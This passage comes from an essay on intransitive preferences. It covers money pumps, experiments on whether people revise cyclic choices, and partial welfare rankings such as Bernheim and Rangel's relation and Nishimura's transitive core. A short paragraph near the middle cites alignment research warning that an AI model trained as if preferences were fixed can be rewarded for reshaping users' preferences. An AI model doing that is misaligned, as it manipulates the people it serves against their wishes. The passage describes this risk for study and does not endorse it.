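In other cycles, every preference seems sensible. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that this can happen when the value of an option depends on what the person rejects, as in some competitions. In the three gambles described earlier, A pays more than B, B pays more than C, and C pays more than A, each with probability 5/9. Suppose a player picks one of two gambles, her rival gets the other, and whoever is paid more wins a trophy. She should pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

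Bar-Hillel and Margalit say that the money-pump argument doesn't apply to choices of this kind. Suppose the player starts with C and her rival has B, which gives her a 4/9 chance of the trophy. She pays to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and each time her rival gets the gamble she gave up. She has C again, but her rival now has A, so her chance is 5/9. She isn't back where she started, so premise 4 fails.

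Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie argued in 2015 that people who don't know what counts as good on some feature can reasonably infer it from the options they see, and that their choices may then be intransitive. Suppose the flat-hunter is new to the city. If she sees commutes of 40 and 32 minutes, she may conclude that long commutes are normal there and take the lower rent. If she sees 40 and 24 minutes, she may conclude that 40 is unusually bad and pay to avoid it. Each choice makes sense given what she inferred from the pair. If this is why her preferences cycle, the cycle should disappear once she knows the typical commute, so a helper can check by telling her.

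None of this defends a flat-hunter who knows the city, has no rival and thinks that 16 minutes matter more than twice as much as 8. Baumann (2022) comes closest to defending her, arguing in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that some intransitive preferences are rational because the importance of a difference between two options needn't be proportional to its size. He accepts that such preferences can lead to hard choices, but denies that they make rational choice impossible.

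### Describing the options more finely

Defenders of transitivity can reply that many of these cycles appear only because the options are described too coarsely. Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, since turning down the mountains would make him a coward. If we separate staying at home without cowardice from staying at home as a coward, he ranks four options consistently, with home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home as a coward. In the competition, we can likewise separate holding C against A from holding C against B.

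Davidson and colleagues had already used this method on changes of mind. They treated the same option at two different times as two alternatives, so a person who changes her mind about it doesn't violate transitivity.

The method can remove any cycle. If we treat "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different options, and do the same for the other flats, the flat-hunter has six options. Each of her three choices compares two of the six, and no option appears in more than one choice. Her choices can't form a cycle, and neither could any other set of choices between pairs. Transitivity would then rule out no pattern of choices, so a helper couldn't use it to notice a mistake.

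Gustafsson therefore limits how finely we may describe options. Two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so the two ways of staying at home are different options. It is hard to see why turning down B rather than C would make flat A a better place to live, so A is still one option and her preferences still form a cycle.

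The drawback of this limit is that transitivity no longer tests only the pattern of someone's preferences. Somebody first has to decide which differences she may reasonably care about, and people will disagree. For instance, she might be happy to pay £10 for C in general but hate paying £10 for C when she could have kept it for nothing. If that counts as a different and worse option, the pump in the table fails, because she would rather refuse and end up with A. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to mind, but many people do seem to mind being taken for a fool, as well as losing the money.

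A helper can at least ask the flat-hunter whether she would care, once she was living in A, which flat she had turned down. If she would, the helper should treat A as two options, one for each flat she might have turned down, and see whether the cycle remains. If she wouldn't, splitting A in this way only hides the problem.

### Protection without a new ranking

The flat-hunter can protect herself from all the pumps described here by never paying to keep a flat she already has, swapping only for a flat she prefers even after any fee, and swapping at most once. She will then end up either with her original flat at no cost or with one she prefers to it. If the agent offers three swaps at £10 each, she pays £10 for B and stops, even if he keeps repeating his offers. If he tries to charge her for keeping C, she refuses, turns down A, and takes B for nothing. She can do all this while still preferring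 A to B, B to C and C to A.

The rule does require her to turn down A once she has B, although she prefers A. By Gustafsson's standard that is a fault, because a swap she has already made shouldn't affect her choice between the flats she can still have. A helper can hold her to the rule without settling that argument. He can ask the agent to put every offer in writing before she accepts any of them, or get her to agree in advance that he may veto a second swap. The self-torturer could get similar protection from a device that locks at a setting he chose beforehand.

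Replacing her preferences with a ranking would also protect her from these pumps. But the helper would have to overrule at least one preference that she has repeatedly confirmed, and the risk of exploitation doesn't help him choose which one, since reversing any of the three would stop the pump.

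## What people want once they see their own cycle

A helper can't tell from the flat-hunter's three choices which one to overrule, but he can show her that they conflict and ask what she thinks. Suppose she decides that a commute 16 minutes shorter isn't worth another £200 a month after all. She now prefers A to C, so she ranks the flats A, B, C, and the helper can sign the lease for A without overruling any choice she still stands by. Her ranking is a considered preference, meaning one that a person endorses after seeing that her choices conflict and thinking about it.

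A helper who plans to serve someone's considered preferences assumes that she will see her cycle as a mistake, since otherwise she has no reason to change any of her answers. He also assumes that reflection will lead her to a ranking, and that she would reach the same one next month. Finally, he assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on who guides her reflection. If her sister's questions lead her to A and the letting agent's questions lead her to C, he still has no single preference to serve.

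### Do people want to be transitive?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, so it is awkward for them to call a choice a mistake. In a Caltech article about her research, the economist Kirby Nielsen says it "sounds crazy" to tell someone who picks apples over oranges that she actually prefers oranges. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) therefore let people judge their own choices.

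Their main experiment had 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Under the transitivity rule, someone who had chosen gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite rule, which would give that person C, to find out how many people would accept a rule regardless of what it did.

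Next, everyone chose between gambles that had produced inconsistencies in earlier experiments. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine how much money they took home.

Most participants (83%) picked the transitivity rule, and 11% picked its opposite. But 43% of those who picked transitivity then violated it at least once. The table converts the percentages Nielsen and Rehbeck report into numbers of conflicts.

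| What people did about the conflict | Picked transitivity, then violated it | Picked the opposite rule, then violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their gambles to fit the rule | 27 | 0 |
| Dropped the rule and kept their gambles | 2 | 11 |
| Left the conflict as it was | 7 | 5 |
| Made some other change | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 22 |

People were far more willing to change their choices of gambles to fit transitivity than to fit most of the other rules. Across all six standard rules in the experiment, when their choices conflicted with a rule, they changed the choices 47% of the time and dropped the rule 13% of the time.

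These results seem to support considered preferences, but they may not apply to the flat-hunter. She probably ranks most things consistently and cycles only over a few flats. The opposite rule would give her a cycle every time, and she doesn't want that either. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who wants to follow a rule only some of the time should pick neither the rule nor its opposite. So the 11% is not an estimate of how many people would accept an occasional cycle.

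The gambles are a bigger problem. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data with stricter statistics. They found that people revised their choices between gambles to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that adding a third option shouldn't reverse a choice between two. They also noticed that in two of the three tests of transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others, both on average and in the worst case. Anyone who violated transitivity there had probably not been paying attention, and could easily see the error afterwards. The flat-hunter's choices differ because none of her flats is obviously the best.

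Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, gave people gambles where they might have a reason to choose inconsistently. To test transitivity, they used two triples based on the regret experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden. They called the standard rules "choice assistants" and left out the opposite rules, which they suspected of making the standard ones look good by comparison. They also let people revise all their decisions, including those that were already consistent.

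Herweg and colleagues analysed the results of 237 students in Bonn, of whom 68% let transitivity determine their choice and 28% violated it at least once. They counted a violation as a mistake if the student corrected her gambles and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. The ranges they report across the four rules imply that at least 30 students violated transitivity intentionally and at most 11 did so by mistake. They had expected that regret might give people a reason to violate the rules. But students behaved much the same whether or not the gambles appeared in columns that made regret easy to anticipate, so the reason for the violations remains unclear.

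"Intentional" is probably too strong for some of these cases. A student may have declined the choice assistant because she likes making her own choices, not because she rejects transitivity. Her earlier answers also stood unless she clicked a button to change them, so a student who had lost interest could count as having violated the rule on purpose. Even so, the large contrast with the Ohio results suggests that people who correct an obvious slip may still defend a cycle over options that are hard to compare.

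### Turning a cycle into a ranking

Someone who wants to be transitive still has to decide which of her choices to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck's screens showed what choice the rule implied, but in a cycle the implied choice depends on where the explanation starts. If it starts from the flat-hunter's choices of A over B and B over C, the rule requires her to take A over C. If it starts from B over C and C over A, the rule requires her to take B over A. A helper who presents one of these as what transitivity requires is steering her towards a particular flat.

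Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoided this problem by asking for a ranking. They recruited 596 students at Cornell University and described five hypothetical plans for investing for retirement, which differed in how much the student could spend each year after the age of 65. The students chose between the plans in each of the ten pairs, in three different formats. If a student's choices in one format formed a cycle, the computer displayed a message that it couldn't rank the plans involved and asked whether the student would like to rank them. Students could tick a box to refuse. In the second round, 237 students returned two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure.

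Among the students who came twice, cycles initially appeared in 38.1% of the cases where one was possible, but in only 5.3% by the end of the second visit. Over both visits, the computer offered them 591 chances to replace a cycle with a ranking, and they accepted 431 (73%).

However, a ranking can't contain a cycle, so everyone who accepted the offer automatically lost the cycle. The 73% shows how often people were willing to rank the plans, but not how often they thought the ranking described their wishes better than their original choices had. When students refused, their most common explanation was that they didn't know which plan they preferred (46% of cases). Other explanations were that the plans were equally good (15%) and that ranking them was too hard (14%). Those students don't yet have the considered preference the helper is asking for.

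Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of their answers that conflicted because of framing. For instance, a student might choose a riskier plan when a diagram showed its chances in two stages, but a safer one when a diagram combined the stages. The student could say that the situations differed enough to justify different choices, or that the choices should match. When asked, students who came twice made 46% of the conflicting pairs consistent. Over the two visits, such conflicts fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. A helper who finds that mixing monthly and daily rents has caused a cycle can therefore expect many people, though not all, to correct it themselves.

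### Does reflection settle the matter?

Most of the improvement had disappeared by the second visit, a few weeks later. The students who came twice averaged 1.1 cycles out of a possible three at the start of the first visit, 0.1 at the end of it, and 0.8 at the start of the second. Most faced different sums of money the second time, so they couldn't simply repeat their earlier rankings. Still, they hadn't acquired a steady way of valuing the plans that they could apply to new amounts. If the flat-hunter ranks three flats today, she may well form another cycle when the agent sends her three more.

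People could form new cycles and still be moving towards the same underlying preferences each time. If so, their final answers on the two visits should agree more often than their first answers. Benjamin and colleagues found that first answers agreed 68.1% of the time and final answers 72.2%. Among students who faced the same sums on both visits, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. Reflection made answers only slightly more consistent between visits, and more than a fifth of final answers still differed even when the sums were the same.

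The students' explanations also support this. When they made two conflicting answers consistent, 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first, but 38% of the time they chose the explanation "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues interpret this as people coming to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the questions gave them a new preference, and that other questions might have given them a different one.

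### How much the experimenter's presence could explain

When a researcher points out a conflict, a student may conclude that she ought to remove it. This pressure is hard to avoid, because a clearer explanation of the conflict sounds more like criticism. In an early study that Benjamin and colleagues describe, MacCrimmon (1968) discussed the rules of decision theory with business executives individually, for about half an hour each. Most of their choices ended up following the rules, but later researchers worried that he had unintentionally nudged the executives towards following them.

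Both main experiments checked whether people revised their choices just to comply. Nobody in Ohio changed their gambles to create a cycle, even though 11% had picked a rule that required one, so pressure to follow a rule isn't enough to make people change their choices. At Cornell, the researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed, and the students changed only 1.9% of them. Some students also chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. This inconsistency persisted through the questioning, occurring in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Students who only wanted to please the researchers would presumably have removed it too.

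The checks are weaker for cycles. Benjamin and colleagues didn't ask anyone whose choices were already consistent to produce a ranking, so they can't say how often people change their answers just because a computer asks for one. The message that the computer "could not figure out" a ranking also suggests that there should be one. The researchers did try to make cycles seem acceptable by first telling students about a man on a game show who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. About 54% of the students said they could imagine feeling like him, but students' answers were almost unrelated to how many cycles they formed themselves.

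Benjamin and colleagues think the pressure was greater in Ohio, because a simple rule is attractive in the abstract and nothing in the experiment reminded people why they might want to break it. Offering the opposite rule doesn't help, because that rule is absurd and gives people no reason to break the sensible one. Slovic and Tversky (1974) had earlier given people arguments for and against independence, the rule about mixing gambles, and people found the argument against it more convincing. MacCrimmon's executives had also read arguments for and against his rules before he talked to them. Bayle and colleagues cite his study as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it, but his discussions may have swayed the executives. Neither the Ohio nor the Cornell experiment gave people an argument for keeping a cycle, such as a defence of the flat-hunter's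 10-minute threshold.

Two online experiments add to the doubt, although neither tested transitivity. Bayle and colleagues repeated the Ohio procedure with 451 people, using only the rule about adding a third option. 51% picked the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the original laboratory sessions, so many people will apparently accept whatever rule they are offered. Those who picked the standard rule and violated it corrected about 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule, a real difference but a much smaller one than in the laboratory.

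In the other experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence on 500 people and measured how well they resisted tempting wrong answers to short puzzles. People with below-average scores changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%, the opposite of what we would expect if careful thought led people to follow the rule. People took 28 seconds on average to change their gambles and 41 to drop the rule. Those who changed their gambles may have felt strongly about the rule, or they may have deferred to it without much thought.

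Pressure probably doesn't explain most of the corrections in Ohio, where many of the cycles were easy to recognise as slips. It could explain much more when a person has no clear view of her own, which was the most common reason the Cornell students gave for refusing to rank. In these experiments, the researchers never established that someone had a lasting cycle, by asking the same questions many times, before asking her what she wanted to do about it. A helper can reduce the pressure by telling the flat-hunter that she may keep all three answers, giving her an argument for each flat, and asking again on another day with the flats in a different order.

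### Is there a ranking underneath?

Some economists think the helper is trying to uncover a preference that already exists. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe poor decisions as ones that people wouldn't make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They want planners to steer people towards the better choice while leaving them free to choose otherwise, which they call libertarian paternalism. They argue that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put either the fruit or the cake at the front, and customers take more of whatever comes first. Likewise, somebody has to decide which flats the flat-hunter compares first.

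In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational chooser inside an error-prone human being, and try to recover that chooser's preferences by stripping away the errors. They call this preference purification, and object that psychology gives no reason to believe that such a chooser exists. For example, a cafeteria customer might choose cake when it is at the front and fruit when it isn't. Being better informed and better at reasoning wouldn't necessarily change her choices, because she may simply want cake more when she sees it first, which isn't an error in reasoning.

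The flat-hunter illustrates their point. She knows every rent and commute, and she has done the arithmetic correctly. Unlimited cognitive ability wouldn't settle whether 16 minutes are worth £200 a month, because that depends on what she cares about. She might change her mind after thinking about it, but we can't assume that an ideal version of her would have a ranking, let alone know what it would be.

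Defenders of considered preferences can keep their proposal without assuming an inner chooser. Benjamin and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats purified preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to her. On this view, the helper suggests a ranking and the flat-hunter decides whether it is hers. The paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* similarly distinguishes preferences that people identify with from those they don't. The flat-hunter might disown her choice of C over A, as a smoker disowns a craving, and the helper could then ignore it. But she might equally identify with all three choices.

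Benjamin and colleagues became more cautious. In their 2020 abstract, they described a procedure to "disentangle preferences from mistakes". In the 2021 revision, they claimed only to give a better measure of the preferences that matter for a person's welfare, and said they hadn't validated the assumption behind it. They suggested checking whether people's later real-life decisions match their reconsidered choices.

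If reflection partly creates preferences, it matters more who guides it. A ranking that the flat-hunter forms while talking to her sister can still be her own, as can an opinion formed in conversation. But the agent could have helped her form a different one. Research on machine assistants raises the same concern. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people often construct preferences from their values when they need them, and that a utility function may not represent those values adequately. They propose that an assistant should meet standards suited to its role, which the people affected could agree on, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences as such. For a flat-hunting assistant, those standards might include showing every option fairly and taking no commission from landlords. Micah Carroll and colleagues add in *AI Alignment with Changing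 and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that training an assistant as if people's preferences were fixed can reward it for changing them in ways those people wouldn't want.

### What a helper may do about a mistake

The case for correction is strongest when the helper can identify a specific error. Douglas Bernheim defends such correction in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), partly in reply to critics of behavioural welfare economics. He sets a choice aside only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood what she was choosing between, and he defers to the remaining choices even if they conflict. His approach therefore doesn't require an inner chooser with coherent preferences. The helper can discard the flat-hunter's answer if she took £36 a day to be cheaper than £1,000 a month. But if she understood all three comparisons, all three count, and Bernheim's approach may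 leave some flats unranked.

On this view, a cycle is a reason to look for a misunderstanding, but it isn't itself a misunderstanding. That seems right, since people can form cycles by applying a rule they understand. It also limits what a helper can achieve by correcting mistakes, because there may be none left once he has explained the rents and the commutes.

Sugden goes further and denies that anyone else needs to fix a person's incoherent preferences. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), and later in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they might want and are willing to pay for. In his view, more opportunity is better for a person whether or not her wants are consistent, and she is responsible for how she uses it. A helper who follows Sugden would find the flat-hunter more flats, give her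 accurate details and let her choose which one to rent. He wouldn't take C off the list just because he thought she didn't really want it.

This approach respects someone who sees her cycle and doesn't mind it, and the helper doesn't have to guess what she would want after ideal reflection. But it gives him little guidance if he has to choose for her, perhaps because she is abroad and the lease must be signed today, since all three flats are available to her. It also seems to give no grounds for objecting to the agent who gets her to take the most expensive flat by showing her the other two first, since she was free to take any of them.

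People may also want help that Sugden would be reluctant to impose. In Ohio, 83% of participants chose to have their decisions made for them using transitivity, although they could have decided for themselves at no cost. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that if someone wants her choices to follow a rule, a policymaker might make her better off by giving her something that fits the rule, even if she might not have chosen it. Sugden's argument counts against doing this without asking her, but not against offering it. A helper can offer to hold the flat-hunter to a ranking, which gives her one more opportunity to take or refuse.

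The offer works only if she can say which ranking she wants. If she wants a ranking but can't say which, she has given the helper permission to overrule one of her choices but hasn't told the helper which one.

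## Partial rankings that survive a cycle

If the flat-hunter can't say which answer to give up, the helper can keep the comparisons her choices consistently support and leave the rest open. This gives a welfare relation, a ranking of what is better for her, inferred from her choices, that may have gaps. The gaps may not matter, because the helper only needs to find one flat that no other beats.

### Asking her to choose from all three flats

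Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y if a person never chooses y when x is available. They call this the unambiguous choice relation. If she sometimes chooses each when the other is available, the relation leaves the two unranked.

Her three pairwise answers contain no such conflict. She has never chosen B when A was available, C when B was available, or A when C was available. The relation therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which is the cycle the helper started with.

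Suppose he now shows her all three flats and she picks A. She could have had C, so C no longer ranks above A. A doesn't rank above C either, because she picked C when he showed her only those two.

| Flats | After three pairwise answers | After she also picks A from all three |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A above B | A above B |
| B and C | B above C | B above C |
| A and C | C above A | Unranked |

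B and C each rank below another flat, but no flat ranks above A, so the helper can sign for A. Bernheim and Rangel use the same pattern of choices as an example. If she had picked B or C from the three instead, that flat would have been the only one with no other flat ranked above it.

The same argument rules out longer cycles. Suppose the relation ranked ten flats in a loop, each above the next and the last above the first. If we offer her all ten, she has to pick one, and the flat ranked above it is also available. But one flat ranks above another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, so the loop can't exist. This proof uses her choice from all ten flats, and without that choice the relation may contain a loop. Bernheim and Rangel therefore assume that we know what she would choose from every finite set of options. Ten flats make 1,013 sets of two or more, so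 in practice a helper would have to predict most of her choices.

The relation isn't always transitive. Here A ranks above B and B above C, but A doesn't rank above C. If she had C, the helper couldn't claim that moving her straight to A would be an improvement. But he couldn't fall into a money pump on her behalf, because a series of swaps to higher-ranked flats never leads back to the start.

Bernheim and Rangel defend their relation as the most informative one that never ranks an option a person chose from a set below another option in that set. Any other relation with this property leaves more pairs unranked.

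But the relation can also permit an option that she wouldn't choose. If somebody else rents B, then A and C are both unbeaten, although she chose C from that pair. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. They accept as reasonable both the conclusion that taking nothing may be best for him, since he chose it, and the conclusion that strawberry may be best, since he chose it over each alternative when the decision was simpler.

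This is less convincing for the flat-hunter, who isn't likely to find two flats overwhelming. If only A and C are left, her choice between those two seems a better guide than the pick she made when B was available. Bernheim and Rangel consider treating whatever she would choose from a set as best in that set, but they reject this because it doesn't settle whether a swap between two options is an improvement when she would choose neither of them. A helper with one lease to sign doesn't need to settle that, so for him the relation adds little to asking her to pick from the flats he can rent.

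The surviving rankings also depend on that one pick from all three flats. If she picks A today and C tomorrow, only the ranking of A above B survives, and A and C are both unbeaten. If she picks each flat at least once, no ranking survives. Further questions can only remove rankings among these flats, so the helper can't use them to resolve her wavering.

### Choices that change with the frame

The relation also applies when a frame has caused the cycle. Bernheim and Rangel call a feature of the choice situation an "ancillary condition" if it may affect what someone picks but a planner doesn't treat it as part of the options. Examples include the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and a label marking one option as the status quo. We then rank x above y only if she never chooses y over x under any of the conditions we count.

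Suppose the flat-hunter ranks the flats A, B, C when the agent quotes monthly rents. When he quotes daily rents, the differences in rent look so small that she rules out A for its 40-minute commute and prefers the cheaper of the other two, so she ranks them B, C, A. If he quotes monthly rents for A against B and B against C, but daily rents for A against C, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which completes the cycle.

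The person prefers B to C whichever way rents are quoted, so the helper can rank B above C without deciding which way is better. A stays unranked against both, because its position depends on the frame. The helper can rule out C, but he still has to choose between A and B. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that if a person faces every set of options in every frame, and chooses consistently within each frame, one option ranks above another exactly when she prefers it in every frame.

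Someone still has to decide which features belong to the options and which belong to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if a planner chose for the person. The colour of a car belongs to the options, because it stays the same whoever chooses. If the planner has to give her a red car or a green car, he can therefore use her own choice between them. The time at which she chooses belongs to the frame, because she makes no choice when the planner chooses for her.

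This test gives another reason not to split flat A into "A when she turned down B" and "A when she turned down C". If the helper signs the lease, she hasn't turned anything down, so her choices between such finely described options wouldn't guide him.

### The transitive core

The unambiguous choice relation needs choices from larger sets. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, uses only choices between pairs, but makes the stronger assumption that the person has a complete and transitive ranking and sometimes chooses against it by mistake. He tries to recover as much of that ranking as her choices allow.

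Write $x\succsim y$ if her choices show that she likes x at least as much as y. The transitive core, which Nishimura writes as $c(\succsim)$, ranks x at least as high as y when

$$z\succsim x\ \text{ implies }\ z\succsim y,\qquad\text{and}\qquad y\succsim z\ \text{ implies }\ x\succsim z,$$

for every option z. In words, anything she likes at least as much as x, she must also like at least as much as y. And if she likes y at least as much as some option, she must like x at least as much as that option too. A preference for x over y drops out if any third option conflicts with it, for example because she prefers y to z and z to x.

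Nishimura derives this formula from six requirements on any rule that turns pairwise choices into a transitive ranking, with or without gaps:

- The rule ranks x at least as high as y only if her choices do.
- If her choices put x at least as high as y, and this comparison isn't part of any cycle, the rule keeps it.
- Renaming the options doesn't change the ranking, apart from the names.
- Reversing all her preferences reverses the ranking.
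- If a comparison survives when we consider a large set of options, it also survives when we consider a smaller set that contains both of them.
- If a comparison survives when we add any single third option, it survives when we consider all the options together.

He proves that the transitive core is the only rule that meets all six, provided we have her preference between every pair. If some pairs are missing, no rule can meet all six.

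The transitive core gives no ranking for the flat-hunter's cycle. She prefers A to B, but she also prefers B to C and C to A, so her preferences involving C conflict with ranking A over B. The other two preferences fail in the same way. No other rule that meets the six requirements could produce a ranking either. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same cycle, so a rule that kept A over B would also have to keep B over C and C over A. Since the ranking must be transitive, A over B and B over C would put A above C, which contradicts her preference for C over A.

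The core can rank something if she wavers over one pair. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C, but between A and C she sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Nishimura treats this as indifference. The core then ranks A above C, because that is the only comparison that isn't part of a cycle. It leaves B unranked against both, even though her preferences about B are firm. The helper can rule out C but can't choose between A and B.

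### One reversed choice among many

The transitive core is more useful when there are many options and few conflicts. Nishimura considers options numbered from 1 to N and someone who prefers the higher number in every pair, except that she prefers 1 to N. Every preference then belongs to some cycle. If N is 100, for instance, she prefers 3 to 2, 2 to 1, 1 to 100 and 100 to 3. If we threw out every preference in a cycle, we would have none left.

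The core keeps 3 over 2, because no third option conflicts with it. The same is true of every comparison among options 2 to 99, so 4,753 of the 4,950 pairs keep their ranking. But the core drops every comparison that involves 1 or 100. For example, she prefers 100 to 3, but she also prefers 3 to 1 and 1 to 100.

Nishimura presents this as a success, since the core drops only the preferences with the most conflicts. The core is less useful to a helper who wants to find her best option, because it leaves options 99, 100 and 1 all unbeaten, even though she prefers 98 of the other 99 options to option 1. If the odd choice was a slip, the core has kept almost all of her ranking but lost the part that shows which option is best.

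The unambiguous choice relation would do better here if she picked the highest number from every larger set. It would rank every pair except 1 and 100, and 100 would be the only unbeaten option. But the helper would need to know her choices from those larger sets, whereas the core uses only her choices from pairs.

### Using third options to compare two others

A third option can also reveal a ranking that a direct comparison misses. For example, the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra grain of sugar might notice only differences of more than 50 grains, and otherwise treat two cups as equal. She would then be indifferent between cups with 10 and 11 grains. But she would prefer the 10-grain cup to a 61-grain cup, and be indifferent between the 11-grain cup and the 61-grain cup. The core therefore ranks 10 grains above 11, and the same method ranks all thousand cups. Nishimura proves that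 this also works for people who ignore differences in utility below a fixed threshold, as long as the options vary enough.

This doesn't help the flat-hunter, although she uses a threshold too. The coffee drinker has a single scale but can't detect small differences on it. The flat-hunter switches from choosing by rent to choosing by commute when the difference in commutes is large enough, so there may be no single scale to recover.

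With payments over time, the core separates clear comparisons from disputed ones. In an earlier example, someone demanded 10% extra for any one-month wait but only 15% for a two-month wait. She would take £100 today over £106 in a month, since she would need £110 to wait. But she would also take £106 in a month over £116 in two months, and £116 in two months over £100 today. Together, these last two preferences imply that £106 in a month is better than £100 today, which contradicts her direct choice, so the core drops the ranking of £100 today over £106 in a month.

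If the later payment is £104, no third payment on these three dates causes a conflict, and the core ranks £100 today higher. If the later payment is £110 or more, the core ranks it at least as high as £100 today. The core gives no ranking only when the later payment is between about £104.50 and £110. Nishimura shows that, for preferences of this general kind, the core ranks one payment above another when it is worth more from the standpoint of every date. A helper could use this to accept or refuse many offers for her without settling how she should discount the future.

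The core gives less help with regret. Nishimura proves that it ranks one gamble above another if the first pays at least as much in every state and more in at least one. It can rank some other gambles too, but he leaves open which ones. For someone who counts attributes, the core always ranks first an option that beats each of the others in pairwise comparison. The cheap flat D, with its 20-minute commute, would therefore rank above A, B and C however they cycle.

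### Adding a rule about gambles

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, have a different explanation for cycles. They suggest that some choices are easy and others hard, and that people contradict themselves on the hard ones. They look for the comparisons a person is sure about and require her other choices to fit with these. If she chooses p over q, and is sure that q is better than r, she should also choose p over r, even if she isn't sure about that last choice.

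The transitive core is the largest part of her preferences with this property. This definition works even when some comparisons are missing, but Nishimura's proof that no other rule will do doesn't cover that case. For gambles, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok add independence, the rule about mixing gambles, and call the result the rational core. To find it, we first work out the transitive core, then keep only the comparisons that still hold when we mix both gambles with any third gamble in any proportion.

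They propose using the rational core to judge what is better for a person, as economists use the Pareto criterion to judge what is better for a group. Under that criterion, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, but many other changes can't be ranked. The rational core also leaves many pairs of gambles unranked, and it ranks only pairs that the transitive core ranks.

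Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok also prove that preference reversals can't arise within the rational core if the person's preferences meet a mild condition about favouring larger payoffs. They conclude that reversals probably come from comparisons people are unsure of. Li and Loomes's finding that participants were often unsure of their direct choices gives this some support. But cycles don't always come from uncertainty, since one of Birnbaum's students kept giving the same cycle.

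Independence is also harder to justify than transitivity as a rule for other people's choices, as Slovic and Tversky's experiment suggested. If the flat-hunter rejects independence after thinking about it, the rational core may leave out a preference between gambles that she still holds, even though it conflicts with none of her other pairwise choices.

### How much ranking people's choices leave

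Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested the unambiguous choice relation and the transitive core on two datasets of real choices. In the first, 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments over several months. Four plans had two instalments and four had three. Within each group of four, the students chose from every possible set of two or more plans, making 22 choices in all, with real payments at stake. The second dataset covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone.

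Bouacida and Martin count x as preferred to y if the person ever chose x when y was available. They use "cycle" more broadly than usual, to include direct reversals, in which someone picks x over y once and y over x another time. For example, a student who chose one plan from a pair but the other from a set of three would have a cycle. Bouacida and Martin's figures therefore don't measure how many people had cycles like the flat-hunter's.

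| | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 102 | 1,193 |
| Had a cycle or reversal | 53% | 100% |
| **Among those people:** | | |
| Pairs ranked by the unambiguous choice relation | 80% | 99.2% |
| Pairs ranked by the transitive core | 76% | 98.5% |
| Options left by the unambiguous choice relation | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left by the transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |

The last two rows give the average number of unbeaten options in a set. An average of 1 would mean that the relation always left only one option unbeaten, so both relations narrowed the choice considerably.

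The student figures look better than they are because more than half the sets were pairs, which can leave at most two options. The breakdown by set size implies that when all four plans were available, about 1.6 remained on average under the unambiguous choice relation and 1.7 under the transitive core. That is a useful reduction, but it often leaves a helper with two plans to choose between.

The high percentages in the grocery data show that large conflicts were rare there, but they are weak evidence about close decisions like the flat-hunter's. When someone spends more in one period than in another, she could usually have afforded the cheaper basket, so the method counts her as preferring the more expensive one. This alone makes many baskets easy to rank. The method also assumes that preferences stayed the same over ten years of purchases, although tastes change.

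### Direct reversals and longer cycles

The unambiguous choice relation drops a pair only if the person has reversed her choice between those two options, so a pair she has never reversed keeps its ranking even when it belongs to a longer cycle. Bouacida and Martin count a reversal as a conflict, not as indifference, so their version of the transitive core also drops reversed pairs. It can drop other pairs too, because of cycles among three options.

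When the flat-hunter picks A from all three flats, she reverses her earlier choice of C over A. The unambiguous choice relation drops that pair and keeps A over B and B over C, so only A is unbeaten. Bouacida and Martin's transitive core drops all three pairwise preferences, because each conflicts with the other two taken together, so the helper is left with all three flats.

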